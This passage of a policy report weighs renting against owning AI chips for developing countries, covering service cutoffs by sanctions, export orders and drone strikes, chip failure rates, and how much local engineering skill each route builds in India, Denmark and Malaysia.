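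Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged "disconnecting" Khan's account but said the company had never stopped serving the court, according to Techzine. Another Microsoft executive told a British parliamentary committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to turn off the email. The company later asked to correct that testimony, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so it is unclear who made the decision. The rest of the court kept its Microsoft services.

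On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is 49 percent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other services without notice. ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025) dates the suspension to Monday 28 July. Nayara said it couldn't reach its own data, and argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to act.

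Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order, and Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, shortly before the hearing. Microsoft said it was discussing with the EU how to keep serving the company. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the court let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if the problem recurred. The court never ruled on whether the suspension was lawful, so other customers can't rely on the case as a precedent.

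Russian companies had more warning. In December 2023, the EU told companies to stop supplying certain business software to Russia by 20 March 2024. Microsoft and Amazon wrote to their customers, giving them time to copy their data, according to The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*. Microsoft reportedly agreed to a short delay before it began what its distributor Softline called "rolling shutdowns" (The Moscow Times, 2024). Oracle had left more abruptly, and customers who lost prepaid licences ended up in litigation.

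The United States followed with its own ban on some cloud and IT services to Russia. It announced the ban on 12 June 2024 and enforced it from 12 September, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2024). Even with months of notice, foreign services were hard to replace. Up to 90 percent of Russia's corporate and state customers used Microsoft, and large banks asked their government to give them until 2027 to replace foreign software.

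### How an export order stopped two AI models

The clearest case of AI access being cut off began on 12 June 2026 and lasted 18 days. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. Amazon's cloud then had to remove the models for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

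Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called the order a misunderstanding and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted organisations from the order on Mythos 5. The department ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

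The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

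The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, which contradicts the government's long-standing position on cloud services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that the same reasoning could extend to many other cloud services, though the department may have meant only to address these models' hacking abilities. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Foreign customers could do little before the order ended.

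A university that rented chips and ran an openly published model on them would have lost nothing, while a ministry with its own cluster would still have lost Fable 5 if its staff used that model through an API. Owning chips protects the work that runs on them, so a country that wants protection also needs models it can run itself.

### When the provider decides

In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft reviewed its own business records and found evidence for parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Brad Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had then disabled specific cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance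 of civilians.

No government ordered this. The decision shows that a cloud company can stop a foreign state's AI services based on its own interpretation of its terms. Microsoft left the ministry's other services running, including cybersecurity work.

Ordinary contract disputes can also cut off access. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer that hasn't paid or appears to have broken the terms, and the customer may have to restore its service elsewhere before a court hears the case. A government that pays its bills late, as many do, should probably worry about this more than about sanctions.

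### Drones, cables and ordinary failures

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Banking and payment services were among those that failed (Kahn, Fortune, 2026).

Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident shouldn't stop them all. Drone strikes badly impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates, while the third kept working with some problems, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

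On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. Data held only in Bahrain is also lost, because the damage there exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to survive (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Amazon added that most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

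A strict data-localization law might forbid those foreign backups. The country could instead allow encrypted copies abroad, with the keys kept at home, or require a second domestic site.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. That reason might not have applied to a locally owned data centre, but a government's own computers are an obvious target in most wars.

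Less dramatic failures are more common. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted services around the world for much of a day. In March 2024, damage to several submarine cables off Ivory Coast slowed or cut internet connections across West Africa. A domestic cluster, whoever owns it, can keep serving local users when international cables fail if its login and management systems don't depend on computers abroad.

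Only the Anthropic and Israeli cases clearly involved AI, and Anthropic's customers lost access to finished models, not rented chips. The ICC and Nayara cases concerned email and office software. The Russian withdrawals and the drone strikes affected general cloud services, which may have included some AI compute. There is still no well-documented case of sanctions cutting off a university's or ministry's access to rented AI chips, although the legal and technical means to do it clearly exist.

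### An owned cluster after the same shock

Suppose the Brazilian university owns its 64 H100s and the US government bans all American supplies and services to it. At first, the machines keep running jobs and the staff can still log in. The university starts losing computing capacity when a server breaks and the manufacturer won't repair it.

Software ages more slowly. Installed programs keep working, although any that check a licence online may stop. Open-source tools such as PyTorch remain available, but new versions may eventually need Nvidia drivers that the university can't officially obtain. Without security updates, staff may have to disconnect the cluster from the internet, which would make it harder for other universities to use.

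Spare parts are the tightest limit on the protection ownership gives. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips, not under sanctions, where repair times depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips. An owner can take parts from broken servers to fix others, and may also be able to buy parts on the black market. Russian buyers still get Cisco's networking equipment through resellers in Asia and Turkey, according to The Record. Smuggled parts cost more, come without a warranty and can lead to further penalties.

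### How many chips would still work after three years?

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. It recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes. GPU faults caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' memory caused 72, according to TrendForce. Together, that is 220 faults, or:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% of chips a year

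This overstates the number of dead chips, because some chips work again after a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of training failures. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73 percent on a 256-GPU cluster. Those shares cover all kinds of failure, so applying them to chip faults is only approximate. It gives a permanent loss of:

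9.1% × (1 − 0.73) = 2.5% a year, or 9.1% × (1 − 0.227) = 7.0% a year

If a fraction f of the remaining chips fails each year and nobody repairs or replaces them, the number left after t years is the starting number × (1 − f)^t. For a cluster of 1,000 chips:

| Assumption | Loss | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts fix 73% of faults | 2.5% a year | 975 | 951 | 927 |
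| Restarts fix 22.7% of faults | 7.0% a year | 930 | 865 | 804 |
| Every fault is permanent | 9.1% a year | 909 | 826 | 751 |
| IBM's low rate, with no repairs | 2% a month | 785 | 616 | 483 |
| IBM's high rate, with no repairs | 5% a month | 540 | 292 | 158 |

The last two rows use hardware failure rates that IBM reported for its own AI clusters, as cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). These rows are probably much too pessimistic, because they assume that each failure permanently removes an equal share of the chips, although staff can often fix a failed cable or power supply. But IBM needed its vendors for many repairs, so an owner cut off from vendors could do worse than the first three rows suggest.

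More recent data from Meta show a lower failure rate. A cluster of about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and faults in GPUs or their memory caused about 32 percent of them (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026)). With eight chips per server, that is about 3.3 percent of chips a year, including faults that a restart would fix. But part of the improvement came from removing unreliable GPUs early, which an owner without replacements would be reluctant to do.

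Older chips have also lasted well. Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server of A100s, a chip released in 2020. Goedecke also mentions an anonymous commenter whose university cluster had lost fewer than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or less than 4 percent a year.

Neither example establishes how reliable newer chips are. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s. The analysis that TrendForce summarises predicted more frequent failures after a year of heavy use. A planner could reasonably assume a failure rate of 7 percent a year and treat 2 percent a month as a bad case.

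At 7 percent, the university's 64 chips would fall to about 51 after three years. If its staff could move chips between servers, they would have six full eight-chip servers. If they couldn't, and the failures were random, only one or two of the original eight servers would still have all their chips working. The others could run smaller jobs but would be awkward for large training runs.

### Sudden loss and gradual decline

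An owner that loses 7 percent of its chips a year still gets about 90 percent of the cluster's full output over three years. The missing 10 percent equals a little under four months of full output. A renter that loses all access at once but finds an equivalent supplier within three months therefore loses less computing than the owner. If the owner loses 2 percent of its chips a month instead, the renter has about ten months to find a new supplier before its losses exceed the owner's.

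This comparison favours renting for work that can wait. A researcher can usually postpone a training run by three months if the data and the latest weights are safe. A hospital that uses a model every day can't make up the lost work later, so the slow decline of owned chips is much easier for it to manage than a three-month interruption.

If one provider ends a contract, the renter can try another. But if the United States bans services to a whole country, all American providers have to stop serving it, and foreign providers that depend on American chips or customers may stop too. During a chip shortage, even an ordinary switch between providers could take months.

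A renter can cheaply avoid the worst result by keeping its own copies of its data, programs and weights. The adapted model in the Brazilian example takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a small portable drive. Nayara complained partly that it couldn't reach its own data, and the customers who lost data in Bahrain had no copies elsewhere. Copies don't replace lost chips, but a renter that has them can restart its work once it finds a new supplier.

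### The risk of a single site

Owning chips protects best against decisions made abroad, but it can increase the danger from local accidents, because a country that can afford only one cluster has nowhere to move its work after a fire. A cloud customer can pay for storage in a second region and rent chips there only when it needs them, if any are available.

A new owner may also lose more capacity to inexperience than to sanctions. *SIGMA* describes a cluster where only 86.3 percent of the chips were available in the first month. Better fault handling raised that to 98.3 percent within about half a year. The initial shortfall of almost 14 percent is twice the loss that the planner's estimate implies for a year without spare parts. Meta, which had far more experience, achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time on its 32,000 GPUs.

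Two sites with 500 chips each would be safer than one with 1,000. But the country would have to pay for two buildings and two sets of staff, and jobs that need more than 500 chips would be harder to run. In places with frequent blackouts, better batteries and generators at one site may prevent more downtime than a second site would.

### Could Washington switch off chips it has already sold?

Some American proposals would let the seller or the government check where exported chips are. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would ban exports of advanced chips that lack a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it.

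One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Shanghai couldn't answer a server in São Paulo in less than about 120 milliseconds, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was much closer to São Paulo. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since network congestion can also cause delays.

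A location check provides information but does not disable the chip. To do that, the manufacturer would have to add something else, such as firmware that stops working unless it receives a new signed permission every few weeks. Researchers have proposed versions of this, and the secret key needed for location checks would make it easier to build.

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia days earlier over the same concern. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that could estimate a chip's location from delays in its communications.

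If chips did need regular permission to run, most of the protection that ownership provides in the decline estimate would disappear, because an owned cluster could stop as suddenly as a rented one. A country whose submarine cables failed might also lose the use of its chips by accident, unless the permissions outlasted the repairs. Before it buys, a government should ask the seller in writing whether anything in the chips or their firmware can stop them from running, and what happens when they can't reach the internet.

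A location check gives Washington some power over owners even if it can't disable their chips. If the check showed that chips had moved, or if an owner refused to comply with it, BIS could deny licences for that owner's next purchase.

### Are cutoffs too rare to matter?

One argument for renting is that cutoffs are rare and hurt American companies. American sanctions on the ICC had reached eleven individuals by the end of 2025. But Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions had not stopped American technology companies from working with the court. Governments in talks with Washington warned that sanctions on the whole court would hurt those companies too. Washington ended its order on Anthropic's models in under three weeks.

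Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, makes the broader economic argument that imports do not necessarily leave a country vulnerable to its suppliers. Allas cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that is concentrated in a few suppliers. The finding is less reassuring for advanced AI chips, since almost all the available ones are American designs.

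Others reply that the threat of a cutoff can have an effect even if no cutoff happens. The International Criminal Court was so worried about losing access to Microsoft's services that it made backup copies of its evidence, according to Reuters reporting cited by Justice Info. The prosecutor's office slowed down for months while staff worked out what the sanctions allowed, and the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product even though the wider sanctions it feared had not been imposed.

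Companies may also do more than the law requires, because the penalties for doing too little are severe. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this. *World Leaders Want American AI — But Fear the Off Switch* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that President Macron of France and Prime Minister Modi of India both raised the danger at the June 2026 G7 summit that Washington could turn off AI their countries depend on. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes a similar risk for American developers, because the government can suspend their main products with little warning.

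Both arguments can be true. Washington might rarely cut anyone off because it would lose too much by doing so, or because customers give in before it has to. It is hard to tell from public evidence which reason applies, since a government that changes its policy under pressure has little reason to admit it. A small, poor country is less able to retaliate than India or France, and less able to afford its own cluster.

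For most universities, the expected loss from a cutoff is small. A renter that lost access for three months once every 20 years would lose an average of 1.25 percent of its computing. For 64 chips rented all year at $3 an hour each, that is worth about $21,000 a year, far too little to justify buying a cluster for protection alone. This figure excludes the harm when essential services stop, which for a tax office or a hospital could be many times the rent.

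Buying chips doesn't remove American leverage, even if the seller calls the system sovereign. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare such products to twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, which gave foreign companies great power over other countries' resources. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies extracted a resource while AI companies offer to supply one. But a government that depends on one foreign company for maintenance and replacements can still come under pressure.

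Owning the chips delays the pressure. A ministry that rents compute might have to settle a dispute within days to keep a hospital system running. If it owned its chips and lost 7 percent of them a year, it could negotiate for two or three years, look for another supplier, or wait for a new administration in Washington.

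## Which route builds more local engineering skill?

Owning a cluster gives local engineers much more practice in running one than renting does. For learning to train models and build applications, regular access to chips matters more than who owns them. India, Denmark and Malaysia have taken different approaches, but the evidence from all three is descriptive, so it can't show how much ownership contributed to any result.

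### Three kinds of skill

People who run data centres and clusters maintain power and cooling, replace failed parts, tune the network and manage the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which chips. People who train and adapt models prepare data, split a model across many chips, notice when training is going wrong and test the result. People who build applications connect a finished model to data such as a hospital's records, and check that its answers are good enough for the doctors who rely on them.

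| Skill | Paying per query for a finished model | Renting chips | Owning a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running data centres and clusters | None | Some software work; the cloud company handles the hardware | Most of it, unless contractors do the work |
| Training and adapting models | Very little | As much as the budget allows | As much as the cluster has room for |
| Building applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |

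The United Arab Emirates shows that a team can learn to train large models on rented chips. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained the 40-billion-parameter version of its Falcon model on 384 A100 chips that it rented from Amazon. The Tony Blair Institute counts Falcon among the leading open models from the Middle East.

Application skills seem to depend even less on local hardware. The institute found that the number of software engineers was growing faster in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Kenya than in any other country it studied, and none of the three has many AI chips. Most of those engineers probably don't work on AI, though, so this is only indirect evidence.

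A hyperscaler's cloud region in the country builds more local skill than renting compute from abroad and less than owning the chips. Local technicians learn to maintain the building and swap servers, but most of the engineers who write and operate the cloud software work elsewhere.

### How many specialists does a cluster of 1,000 chips need?

Running a cluster in rented data-centre space probably takes about ten people: two for servers and repairs, two for the network and storage, two for the scheduler and monitoring, one for security, two to help users, and a manager. The earlier cost example assumed six engineers, which is enough to keep the machines running but leaves them little time to help users. A supplier's maintenance contract could reduce the number of staff needed.

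Ten people can share on-call duty, but they can't staff the site at all hours. After holidays and sickness, one person covers about 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so keeping a single desk occupied around the clock takes five people. An owner with its own building also needs electricians, cooling technicians and guards.

Ten specialists at $50,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, about 3 percent of the cluster's yearly cost in the earlier example. Finding them is likely to be harder than paying them, because engineers who can trace a fault through a thousand linked chips can also work for cloud companies, often for several times a public salary.

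The size of the cluster affects how much the staff learn. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have about 173 interruptions a year, or one every two days. The Brazilian university's 64 chips would have about 11 a year. Its engineers would see each kind of fault so rarely that they might have to diagnose it from scratch each time.

### India's subsidised pool

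Private companies own most of the chips in India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The government approves these companies, then subsidises start-ups and researchers who rent from them. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists large groups such as Jio and Tata among the 14 successful bidders, along with specialists such as Yotta and E2E Networks. Staff at these companies can learn to run clusters, while the start-ups learn to train models on rented chips.

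The pool is cheap to use. *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), a newspaper column, reports that the pool has over 38,000 chips and a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees an hour, or $0.72 at 90 rupees to the dollar. Before the subsidy, the lowest bids for H100s were around 140 rupees, or $1.56. Both rates are well below the $2.74 that customers of specialist clouds were paying in mid-October.

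Many of the chips seem to be underused. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and the government is likely to encourage the companies to sell computing to customers anywhere in the world. That would keep their operating staff busy, but it wouldn't give Indian model builders any more practice.

Government figures from August also suggest low use. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, told parliament that the government had approved 237 projects for 9.32 million subsidised chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The 18,693 chips from the first round of bidding could supply that many hours in three weeks. The approvals average about 39,000 chip-hours per project, slightly more than the Brazilian university's job would take.

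The figure probably leaves out the largest users. The start-up Sarvam AI won the use of 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025. That is about 18 million chip-hours, almost twice the total for all 237 projects. Even with Sarvam's share added, the first-round chips could supply the total in only about two months.

In late October, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian companies building AI as struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Such a shortage can exist while other chips sit idle, because a start-up may need newer chips than the pool offers, or need them before officials can approve its application. Some of the 38,000 chips may also not be installed yet, since the total includes those that companies have won approval to supply.

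The government plans to add another 10,000 chips and buy five years of time on them in advance. At the average bid of 115 rupees an hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, almost half of the mission's budget. The companies would get paid whether or not anyone used the chips, so the government would pay for idle chips without owning them.

The programme's clearest results are models. ANI lists Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI. These are good evidence that Indian teams can train large models, but weaker evidence that the programme taught them how, because the government selected teams that already looked capable.

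Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that India should judge itself by the depth of its AI industry, not by how much computing it hands out. They were answering criticism of Sarvam, which now plans to host open models, including Chinese ones, for customers. Some Indians see that as a poor return on public support. But serving other developers' models to many customers at once is demanding engineering work, and more Indian companies are likely to need people who can do it than people who can train a model from scratch.

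India also has state-owned machines. The separate National Supercomputing Mission has deployed 40 of them, according to Mehta (2026) in *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research*. For AI, the government has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a public data centre in Delhi, which was still on order in August.

### Denmark's Gefion

Denmark's largest AI supercomputer, Gefion, is close to the owned national cluster that many ministers have in mind. It opened in October 2024 with 1,528 H100s. The private Novo Nordisk Foundation committed about 600 million kroner and the state's export and investment fund committed 100 million, according to EconoTimes' *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator* (2026). The two funders set up a company, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), to run it.

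The owners hired other companies for much of the physical work. The French company Eviden installed Gefion in a Copenhagen data centre owned by the American company Digital Realty, according to Datatechvibe's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Inaugurates DCAI’s Danish Supercomputer*. DCAI's staff therefore learn about scheduling, security and users, but probably less about power, cooling or building a cluster.

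In August 2026, Computerworld's *Den danske supercomputer Gefion genopstår i ny version* (2026) described a new Gefion cluster of 128 B300 chips for generative AI. With the original H100s, that would make 1,656 chips, but DCAI gives a total of "more than 1,540". Either some of the B300s are not yet in service or the company hasn't updated its figure.

In October, DCAI committed a further 250 million kroner to hardware and prepared to hire many more people, according to Computerworld's *Investerer kvart milliard kroner i dansk supercomputer* (2026). In November, its investors announced about 500 million kroner of new money, including 325 million from the Danish software company Netcompany. Netcompany also plans to supply software that controls who can use the machine. This will let a Danish company develop and test a product on a large cluster, which would be hard to arrange at a hyperscaler.

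DCAI's chair, Nana Bule, says Gefion is approaching full capacity, but that doesn't show how many people are learning on it. One company training a large model for months could fill the machine as easily as 500 students could. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Denmark Unveils AI Supercomputer Gefion Powered By NVIDIA’s DGX SuperPOD* lists six pilot projects at the launch. Two years later, Netcompany mentioned users in defence, health care and research but gave no numbers.

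Norway publishes better figures for its national research machines. In 2025 they had almost 2,400 active users and nearly 750 projects, according to Sigma2's *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead*. They supplied 4.98 million GPU-hours, about as much as 570 chips running all year, though many of the users probably needed only ordinary processors. Sweden's machines served 3,352 projects that year, according to NAISS (2026), the national computing organisation. A public research service probably gives more people some experience than a commercial cluster of similar size does, but the commercial cluster may give a few teams deeper experience.

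The Novo Nordisk Foundation says Denmark had no GPU-accelerated supercomputer before Gefion. But Danish researchers could already use LUMI, in Finland, because Denmark is one of the countries that share it. They may therefore have learned some of the model-training skills they now use on Gefion by working on LUMI.

### Malaysia's foreign-owned data centres

Malaysia has far more data-centre capacity than Denmark, but foreign companies own most of it and serve customers elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute counted 210 megawatts of new capacity in 2024 and attributed the growth partly to demand from Singapore. The forecast of about 3,500 megawatts by 2027 and the trade ministry's count of 117 approved projects both include sites that may not be operating yet.

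Nobody knows, not even the government, how many AI chips are in Malaysia or how many Malaysians use them. A Malaysian start-up can rent chips in Virginia almost as easily as in Johor, so having a data centre nearby gives its engineers little extra practice.

YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, runs its own data centre with Nvidia chips in Johor and released a Malay-language model called ILMU in 2025. This fits the idea that chip owners are keener to build local models, but YTL may simply have had the money and ambition to both own chips and build a model.

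| Measure | India | Denmark | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main owners of the chips | Indian companies | A private foundation, the state and Netcompany, through DCAI | Foreign companies |
| Chips | Over 38,000, perhaps not all installed; 10,000 more planned | 1,528 H100s and up to 128 B300s | Unknown |
| Price to users | About 65 rupees ($0.72) an hour after subsidy | Unknown | Market rates |
| Users | 237 projects, plus the teams building large models | Six pilot projects in 2024; no later count | Unknown |
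| Utilisation | Low, according to an official | Nearly full, according to DCAI's chair | Unknown |
| Models | Several, the largest with 105 billion parameters | Unknown | ILMU, from a local owner |
| Engineers trained | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row matters most here. The Indian government reports related activity, such as 11 hackathons and innovation challenges that produced 62 prototypes and 20 systems now in use at public bodies. It has also approved 58 AI centres of excellence and started work on 22 of them. These are signs that people are learning, but they don't measure how many can now do a job they couldn't do before.

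### Training pledges

US cloud companies often announce training programmes alongside their data centres. In May 2024, Microsoft said it would invest $2.2 billion in Malaysia and provide AI training for 200,000 people there. In January 2025, it promised to train 10 million people in India by 2030. That December, it doubled the target and reported that it had already trained 5.6 million. Amazon promised in 2020 to give free cloud training to 29 million people worldwide by 2025, and reported reaching 31 million a year early.

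The companies have therefore trained large numbers of people by their own count, but they counted learners, not engineers. India's technology industry employs somewhat under 6 million people, so Microsoft can't have turned 5.6 million Indians into engineers within a year. Most must have taken short courses. Someone who spends an afternoon learning to write prompts can count the same as someone who spends six months learning to manage servers.

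Certificates are somewhat better evidence, because the holder has to pass a test. But the test usually covers the company's own products, and passing it doesn't show that anyone will hire the person. To find out whether training leads to jobs, a company would have to follow its learners for a year or two and compare them with similar applicants who didn't get a place. The headline totals for Malaysia, India and the world include no such comparison.

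As part of the deal to approve a data centre, a government could ask for 50 paid two-year apprenticeships instead of 50,000 course places, and for a report on where the apprentices work afterwards.

### Permanent jobs at data centres

Data centres employ many people during construction and few afterwards. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that a typical American data centre employed 1,688 local workers while under construction and supported 157 local jobs a year once it was running. The 157 includes jobs at other local businesses, so the data centre itself employs fewer people.

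The largest sites employ very few people for their size. When Meta announced a $10 billion data centre of about 2,000 megawatts in Louisiana in 2024, the state expected 500 permanent jobs, or one for every 4 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws roughly 1.5 megawatts, so at that ratio it would account for less than half a job at a site like Meta's. A separate owned cluster needs about ten specialists.

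Owning chips therefore creates more skilled jobs per chip, mainly because small clusters use labour inefficiently. The extra wages are a drawback if a ministry wants cheap computing, but they may be worth paying if it wants ten people who know how to run a cluster.

Estimates of permanent data-centre jobs in Malaysia range from fewer than 900 to about 18,000. The low estimate applies the Louisiana ratio to 3,500 megawatts, and the high one applies the Chamber's figure to all 117 approved projects. Malaysia's sites are mostly smaller than Meta's and probably employ more people per megawatt, so the actual number is likely in between. Prime Minister Anwar's warning that the new US rule could affect tens of thousands of workers is most plausible if he was also counting people who build and supply the data centres.

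Claims that owned clusters create jobs need the same caution. The announcement of Gefion's new funding suggested that it could help create businesses and jobs, according to Euronews' *Denmark wants its AI supercomputer to power new businesses and jobs* (2026). The investors have not yet reported how many jobs the first 700 million kroner created.

### Does operating hardware teach what renting can't?

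The case for ownership is that engineers learn some things only by being responsible when things break. An owner has to work out whether a job failed because of a chip, a cable, a driver or the user's program, while a renter restarts it on another machine and never finds out. For example, the operators of the *SIGMA* cluster took about half a year to sharply cut the share of chips that were out of action.

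Owners can also see how everyone uses the machines, while a customer who rents eight chips can see only how those eight are used. An engineer with administrator access can discover that small jobs are tying up whole chips, as they were on the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, and fix the problem.

India's experience suggests that this knowledge can build up over decades. After the United States declined to sell it a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, India set up a public research centre, C-DAC, which completed its own machine, PARAM 8000, in 1991. C-DAC now designs servers for the country's national supercomputers. But its engineers learned by building computers, not just operating them, so a ministry that buys finished Nvidia servers would probably learn less.

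Local engineers also learn little from ownership if contractors do everything. A government that buys a cluster partly for the skills should require the supplier to train local staff during installation and then hand the work over to them by a fixed date.

### Would the engineers be more useful elsewhere?

*We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (Vota, 2025) argues that developing countries should concentrate on applications and on adapting open models. Vota cites Intelehealth, a telemedicine platform that halved the time to diagnosis by using general models adapted to local conditions. Vota works in this field and gives no source for the claim that about 90 percent of uses don't need sovereign control. The point about priorities is still a good one. If a country has 50 engineers who understand large AI systems, running one cluster of 1,000 chips would take ten of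 them, a number that would make no difference in India.

Sahdev similarly argues that India should spend more of the IndiaAI budget, over 40 percent of which goes to computing, on data in the country's many languages, because the world's chip makers will keep making computing cheaper. Rents rose during 2026, so computing won't necessarily get cheaper every year. But a chip bought in 2026 will be nearly worthless in eight years, while a good collection of recorded speech in a neglected language and the experience of the people who assembled it will still be useful.

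Some of the apparent conflict comes from treating "sovereign AI" as one thing. ICTworks, a website that Vota co-founded, points out that a country's own language model will usually run on foreign chips, often in foreign data centres, and that the local work is mainly adapting the model. This is a fair criticism of claims to independence, but it also partly favours renting as a way to build skill, because local engineers can learn to adapt models on anyone's chips.

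### Do cloud credits reach more people?

Credits, which a student or start-up can spend on rented computing, reach more people sooner. At $60 per student, as in the courses described earlier, $1 million would cover almost 17,000 students, far more than a university would have the teachers for. The first students could start this term, whereas Isambard-AI took 14 months to build and test, even with an experienced British team.

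Credits work less well for teaching deep skills. A student with 40 hours of chip time can learn to adapt a small model but not to manage a month-long training run. The practice ends when the credits run out, and a cloud company that gives them away hopes the student will go on to buy its services. A government can reduce this pull towards one company by buying credits itself and letting users choose among several providers, much as India's programme does.

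### What if the trained staff leave?

Engineers who can run AI clusters are in demand everywhere, so a country may pay to train people who then leave to work elsewhere. If a fifth of a ten-person team leaves each year, only about five of the original members remain after three years. The team has to hire two specialists a year to stay the same size, and losing one key person can stop the cluster for weeks.

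Emigration can also be an argument for local computing. The Tony Blair Institute warns that countries may lose their graduates if they have no computing for them to use. Researchers who can train models at home have one less reason to move, but rented chips could also let them do that. Jobs running a cluster, though, exist only where someone owns or operates one. Both effects are plausible, and the evidence from the three countries doesn't show which is larger.

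Some people who leave the public cluster will stay in the country. If a Malaysian engineer moves from a university to Microsoft's data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the university loses an engineer, but that person can still teach colleagues, start a company or come back.

### How to isolate the effect of ownership

India, Denmark and Malaysia differ in wealth, population, universities and industry as well as in who owns the chips, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ownership. India trained more large models than Denmark, for example, but it also has about 240 times as many people. Comparing Denmark before and after Gefion can't isolate the effect either, because AI changed so much everywhere in those two years.

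A lottery could test which route builds more local engineering skill. A development bank could pick 20 similar universities in developing countries and give ten of them, chosen by lot, a 64-chip cluster each. The other ten would get the same number of chip-hours from a cloud company, and both groups would get the same courses and the same number of support staff. After three years, independent examiners would ask engineers from both groups to diagnose a broken server, recover a failed training run, adapt a model and put it to use in a clinic. The bank would also record who had found skilled work, at what salary and in which country.

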